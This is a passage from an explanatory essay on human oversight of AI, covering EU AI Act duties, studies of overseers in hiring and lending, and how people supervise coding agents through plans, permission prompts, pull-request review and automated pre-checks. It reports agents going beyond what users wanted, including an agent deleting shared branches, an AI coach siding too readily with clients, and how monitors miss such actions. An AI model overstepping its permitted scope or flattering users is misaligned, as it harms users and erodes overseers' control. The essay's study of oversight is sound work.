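It may also be hard to prove that oversight has failed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that people disagree about what is fair in decisions such as hiring. It is unclear whether an overseer must apply the provider's idea of fairness or may use another. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to show that an overseer relied too much on the machine, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable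 proof for now. The tutors had the same problem on a smaller scale because nobody had told them what a good answer from the assistant looked like.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, leaves the duty to appoint competent overseers unchanged.

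Data protection law already gives people in the EU the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EDPS warns that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its paper does not claim to interpret the law, so this warning to employers is not a legal test.

### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

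In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore leave an algorithm's risks in place but make it look safe, so government agencies face less scrutiny when they adopt it. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame the overseer, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

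Good evidence supports part of the first claim. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that overseers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. But saying that oversight never works goes too far, because Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI.

A human role can also protect people without anyone having to spot mistakes. New Zealand's software could accept claims but not refuse them, however careless the staff were. Green's argument is strongest against an agency that relies on people to catch errors and has never checked whether they can.

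### Recruiters, bankers and a biased program

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) is a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether overseers can prevent discrimination. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could keep or repay borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

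Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair, as if hiring or lending. Some got recommendations from the generic program, some from the fair one and some from neither. The researchers told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make them more sceptical, and they followed the generic program as readily as others followed the fair one. Neither group followed its program closely, and even when the program clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The recommendations still changed the results. Participants without a program favoured women, those with the fair program showed no gender preference, and those with the generic program favoured men. Without a program, participants also favoured Germans,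 and the fair version did not remove that bias.

The researchers conclude that participants trusted the programs too little and overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences. The second conclusion needs some care, because participants' preferences influenced their choices just as much when they had no program.

How the researchers paid participants may also explain part of the result. Participants earned more if the person they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either program. They got nothing extra for being fair. This makes the experiment a less pure test of oversight, but many employers create similar incentives. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants about how they made decisions. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, these participants put the company first. They also asked for guidance on when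 to override AI.

The sums of money were small and nobody lost a real job, so recruiters might be more careful at work. The "fair" program still used income, which may differ between men and women. Even so, removing gender from the program's inputs reduced gender bias more than warning people about it did. The result supports Green on discrimination, since the overseers did not correct the bias even after the researchers told them about it.

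### Proof before use

One reply to Green is to keep oversight rules but make organisations prove that the oversight works. An article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require this. The article acknowledges that oversight sometimes succeeds, for example when child welfare experts corrected a program's wrong advice. But in an experiment by the same researchers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The EDPS wants standard measures of how well oversight performs, and public evaluation and approval of systems before deployment. Under a similar proposal from Green, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence for its planned oversight, and the public would then review both.

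A benefits agency could run such a test with past cases whose right answers it has established independently. Suppose ten assessors each handle 200 cases at their normal pace, and the tool is wrong in 10 of each assessor's cases. If they catch 60 of the 100 errors but also overturn 5 per cent of the 1,900 right answers, they add 95 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 135, so the tool alone would have made fewer errors. A test that counted only caught errors would not show this. The agency should also compare the results for different groups of claimants, because a good average can hide discrimination.

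Assessors may check more carefully when they know that someone is testing them, so a good result before launch is weaker evidence than a bad one. Planting errors after launch can show whether their performance lasts. The agency has to repeat the test when the tool changes significantly. It could agree on these changes with the maker beforehand, much as the FDA authorises plans for changes to medical devices. Small organisations may not be able to afford this testing. The provider could do most of it for them, but the assessors it uses would need a realistic workload, since results from a quiet laboratory may not apply to a busy office.

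When people disagree about what is fair, the agency has to choose a standard before it can score anyone, and it should publish that standard so claimants can challenge it. If the assessors fail the test, their employer can give them more time, better information or fewer cases, and test them again. If they still fail, the agency cannot count their oversight as a safeguard, and it should use the tool only if the tool is safe enough without them.

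## Can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can be read?

An assessor checking a recommendation has one answer to review, and nothing happens until she accepts it. An AI agent carries out many steps, and some may already have taken effect by the time she looks. Suppose a benefits office asks an agent to clear up duplicate claimant records. The agent compares the records, merges those that match, deletes the spares and emails claimants their new reference numbers. Staff may be able to restore a deleted record from a backup, but they can't take back the emails.

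Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, rank systems by how much they are allowed to do, from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. They warn against treating a takeover button as proof that someone has effective control. Control is also harder when an agent takes many steps. If an agent takes 200 steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance of at least one mistake is 18 per cent, and the overseer doesn't know which step to check.

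Mitchell and colleagues point out that the overseer is usually also the user. Unlike an assessor, whose job is to check, the person who wants the records cleared up is trying to get something else done. Each time the agent asks for permission, she has to stop and think about what could go wrong, and wanting to finish gives her a reason to say yes.

AI agents can produce more than people can read, so people have to choose what to look at and when. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal research and engineering platform. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in a single incident. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need more than 14 working weeks to read them all.

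### Where a person can step in

The office worker could oversee the agent at five points.

| Position | What she might do | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Forbid the agent to delete anything | Harm she didn't think to forbid |
| Approving a plan | Notice that matching by name and birth date would merge two strangers | Departures from the plan |
| Confirming an action | Refuse to let it delete record 4417 | Whether 4417 is a duplicate, if the request doesn't show the record |
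| Monitoring | Stop it when it has deleted far more records than she expected | Mistakes that look like normal work |
| Inspecting the result | Compare some merged records with the originals | Harm that she can no longer undo |

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed its code afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Stepping in also didn't work very well. One developer corrected an agent, but it did not get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

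Reviewing the result was hard too, because there was a lot of code and the developers had not written it. After asking the agent to fix one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. One developer still read every line. Others assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary. Developers also tended to trust agents on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

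Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. That seems fair, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Tests written by a person who understands the request are a real check, but if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. The interviews can't measure how many mistakes got through, and they took place in July and August 2025, before many developers began giving agents longer tasks.

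### Planning with the agent

Planning seems a promising stage for people to focus their oversight, because a plan is fairly short and they see it before the agent acts. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers concentrated their supervision there. They told agents what a feature should *not* do as well as what it should, and had several agents work on a plan so that disagreements would expose gaps. They kept the plan in view during the work because, as one developer put it, agents were "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

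Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that people think harder about plans, although plans may also be wrong more often or give people more to disagree about.

The two developer studies describe shared planning but do not test whether it helps people catch mistakes. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning developers either to plan with an agent or just to give it instructions, and then having the agent depart from the request in a few places. Developers who planned might notice more departures because they knew what to expect, or fewer if agreeing on a plan made them less inclined to check the code.

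### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many similar ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97 per cent. Anthropic thinks many users are approving by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless and useful, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them.

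An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5 per cent refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

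Fatigue seems to explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but not why most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because the project wasn't theirs. Developers may be more careful with their own files.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Of the 116 that it let through, the testers had refused only 6. Requiring approval from both the check and the person would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result, and clearly dangerous commands may be unusually easy for software to recognise. Even so, a person who clicks "approve" all day seems a very weak safeguard.

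### Twice as much code to review

Developers usually submit finished work as a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

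The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster, so the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later about 310. On the same scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

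The merge rate fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, called *reverts*, fell slightly. These figures do not establish that review was still good enough, because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate, and the revert rate depends on the quality of the code as well as the review.

| Per 1,000 pull requests (invented numbers) | Before | After |
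|---|---|---|
| Faulty when submitted | 100 | 25 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 80 | 5 |
| Faults that get through | 20 | 20 |
| Reverts, if people later find and undo half | 10 | 10 |

In this example, the revert rate stays at 1 per cent even though the share of faults that reviewers catch falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Automated review could hide a decline in human review in the same way. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, and some faults take years to show. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests fixing bugs grew faster than pull requests in general, but they couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

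There is also some evidence that reviewers were not careless. After the company set its target, its AI-written pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments than similar ones without AI, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, though they can't rule out slower damage.

Studies of open-source projects seem to disagree about how often code goes unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated the rate separately for each project and found that the typical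 project merged almost nothing without review.

Part of the difference probably comes from the counting method, since a few very busy projects can dominate a pooled total. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for 332 active projects. Human review was 3 to 12 percentage points less common for AI pull requests, but the gap was no longer consistent when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. People may also read code without leaving a comment.

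A high number of comments is also weak evidence of human attention unless the count excludes comments written by software. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people, and took this as a sign of more active review. However, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents had written 72 per cent of the comments in its data.

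### Remedies, and where the evidence comes from

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support overseers. Evidence from work with agents already backs some of these, while the evidence for others comes from research in older settings.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Bounded permissions: the agent may take only certain actions without asking | In use with agents, but users often widen the limits |
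| Batch review: the person reviews a completed set of changes together | Pull requests work this way, and human review fell behind as they multiplied |
| Automated pre-checks: software checks an action before it happens | Tested on agents by Anthropic, which sells the check |
| Monitoring review behaviour: the employer looks for signs that checking has become careless | Borrowed mainly from research on other decision aids, such as hospital alerts |
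| Rotation between tasks | Borrowed from experiments with older automation |

*Bounded permissions* can save attention for the actions that need it. Suppose the records agent takes 300 actions and the office worker has 25 minutes to oversee it. If she has to approve every action, she has 5 seconds for each. If only the 12 that are hard to undo need her approval, she has about two minutes for each. But the permissions have to be narrow enough to hold back the risky actions. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

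*Batch review* would suit the other 288 actions. The agent could make its changes in a copy of the database, and the worker could compare the copy with the original before accepting the changes. She would then see patterns she could miss when reviewing requests one at a time, such as 40 merged records from the same street. This doesn't work for emails, because they have already been sent by the time she reviews the batch.

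*Automated pre-checks* have the strongest results so far. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway its decision. In an early test, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

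In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. Anthropic says the check is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that it could be a step backwards for someone who actually considers every request.

*Monitoring review behaviour* could show when a reviewer has stopped being careful. An employer might notice that she approves as many actions as before but spends less time on each, or that she spends no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues also propose a new measure, which is whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measures. For example, she could leave a request open for longer without reading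 it.

Employers can test the agent as well as the person, for instance by asking it to summarise a file they have deleted and seeing whether it reports that the file is missing or invents a summary. Mitchell and colleagues would also keep the overseer separate from anyone who benefits from the agent's work. In the benefits office, a colleague could decide whether to approve the deletions. That removes the temptation to say yes, but the colleague would have to learn enough about the task to judge each deletion.

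Reviewing a sample is another way to cope with volume. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that had held 352,649 conversations with therapy clients. Software scores every conversation, and clinicians review safety incidents, poorly rated conversations and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal problems that the scoring misses. Clinicians found, for example, that the coach sided too readily with clients in their quarrels with other people. The paper is a company's account of its own product, with no controlled test, and reviewing a coach's conversations is easier than reviewing the actions of an agent that can delete files.

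### Will the problem go away?

One view is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and there is some evidence for this. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Among open-source projects that merge some work without review, 69 per cent of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of bug fixes. People seem to be saving their attention for riskier changes.

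Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent prompts them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. What people adapt to also matters. Reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied adapted to a heavier load mostly by approving more work without comment, which kept the work moving but wouldn't make oversight safer.

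Others expect better tools to be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that explanations and logs are little use to someone too tired to read them, and that no screen can fix an unreasonable workload. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence for better tools than their argument suggests, because the automated check did far better than people and did not get worse as sessions went on. But the check replaced the person's approval rather than improving it. People still have to decide what the check should block and find out what it misses.

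The most ambitious view is that agents will become so reliable that nobody needs to oversee them. Leaving some routine steps unsupervised may already be right, since a person who often overturns correct actions makes a good system worse. Mitchell and colleagues object that the general claim depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training agents on the approvals of inattentive people could make those agents harder to oversee. Zhu and Cai add that a well-known measure of how long a task AI can handle is based on a 50% success rate, far below what many jobs require.

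Even a very reliable agent can't always know what a vague request means. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent deleted branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. It made no technical mistake, and a more capable agent might have done the same. The agent needed to ask which branches the user meant before deleting any.
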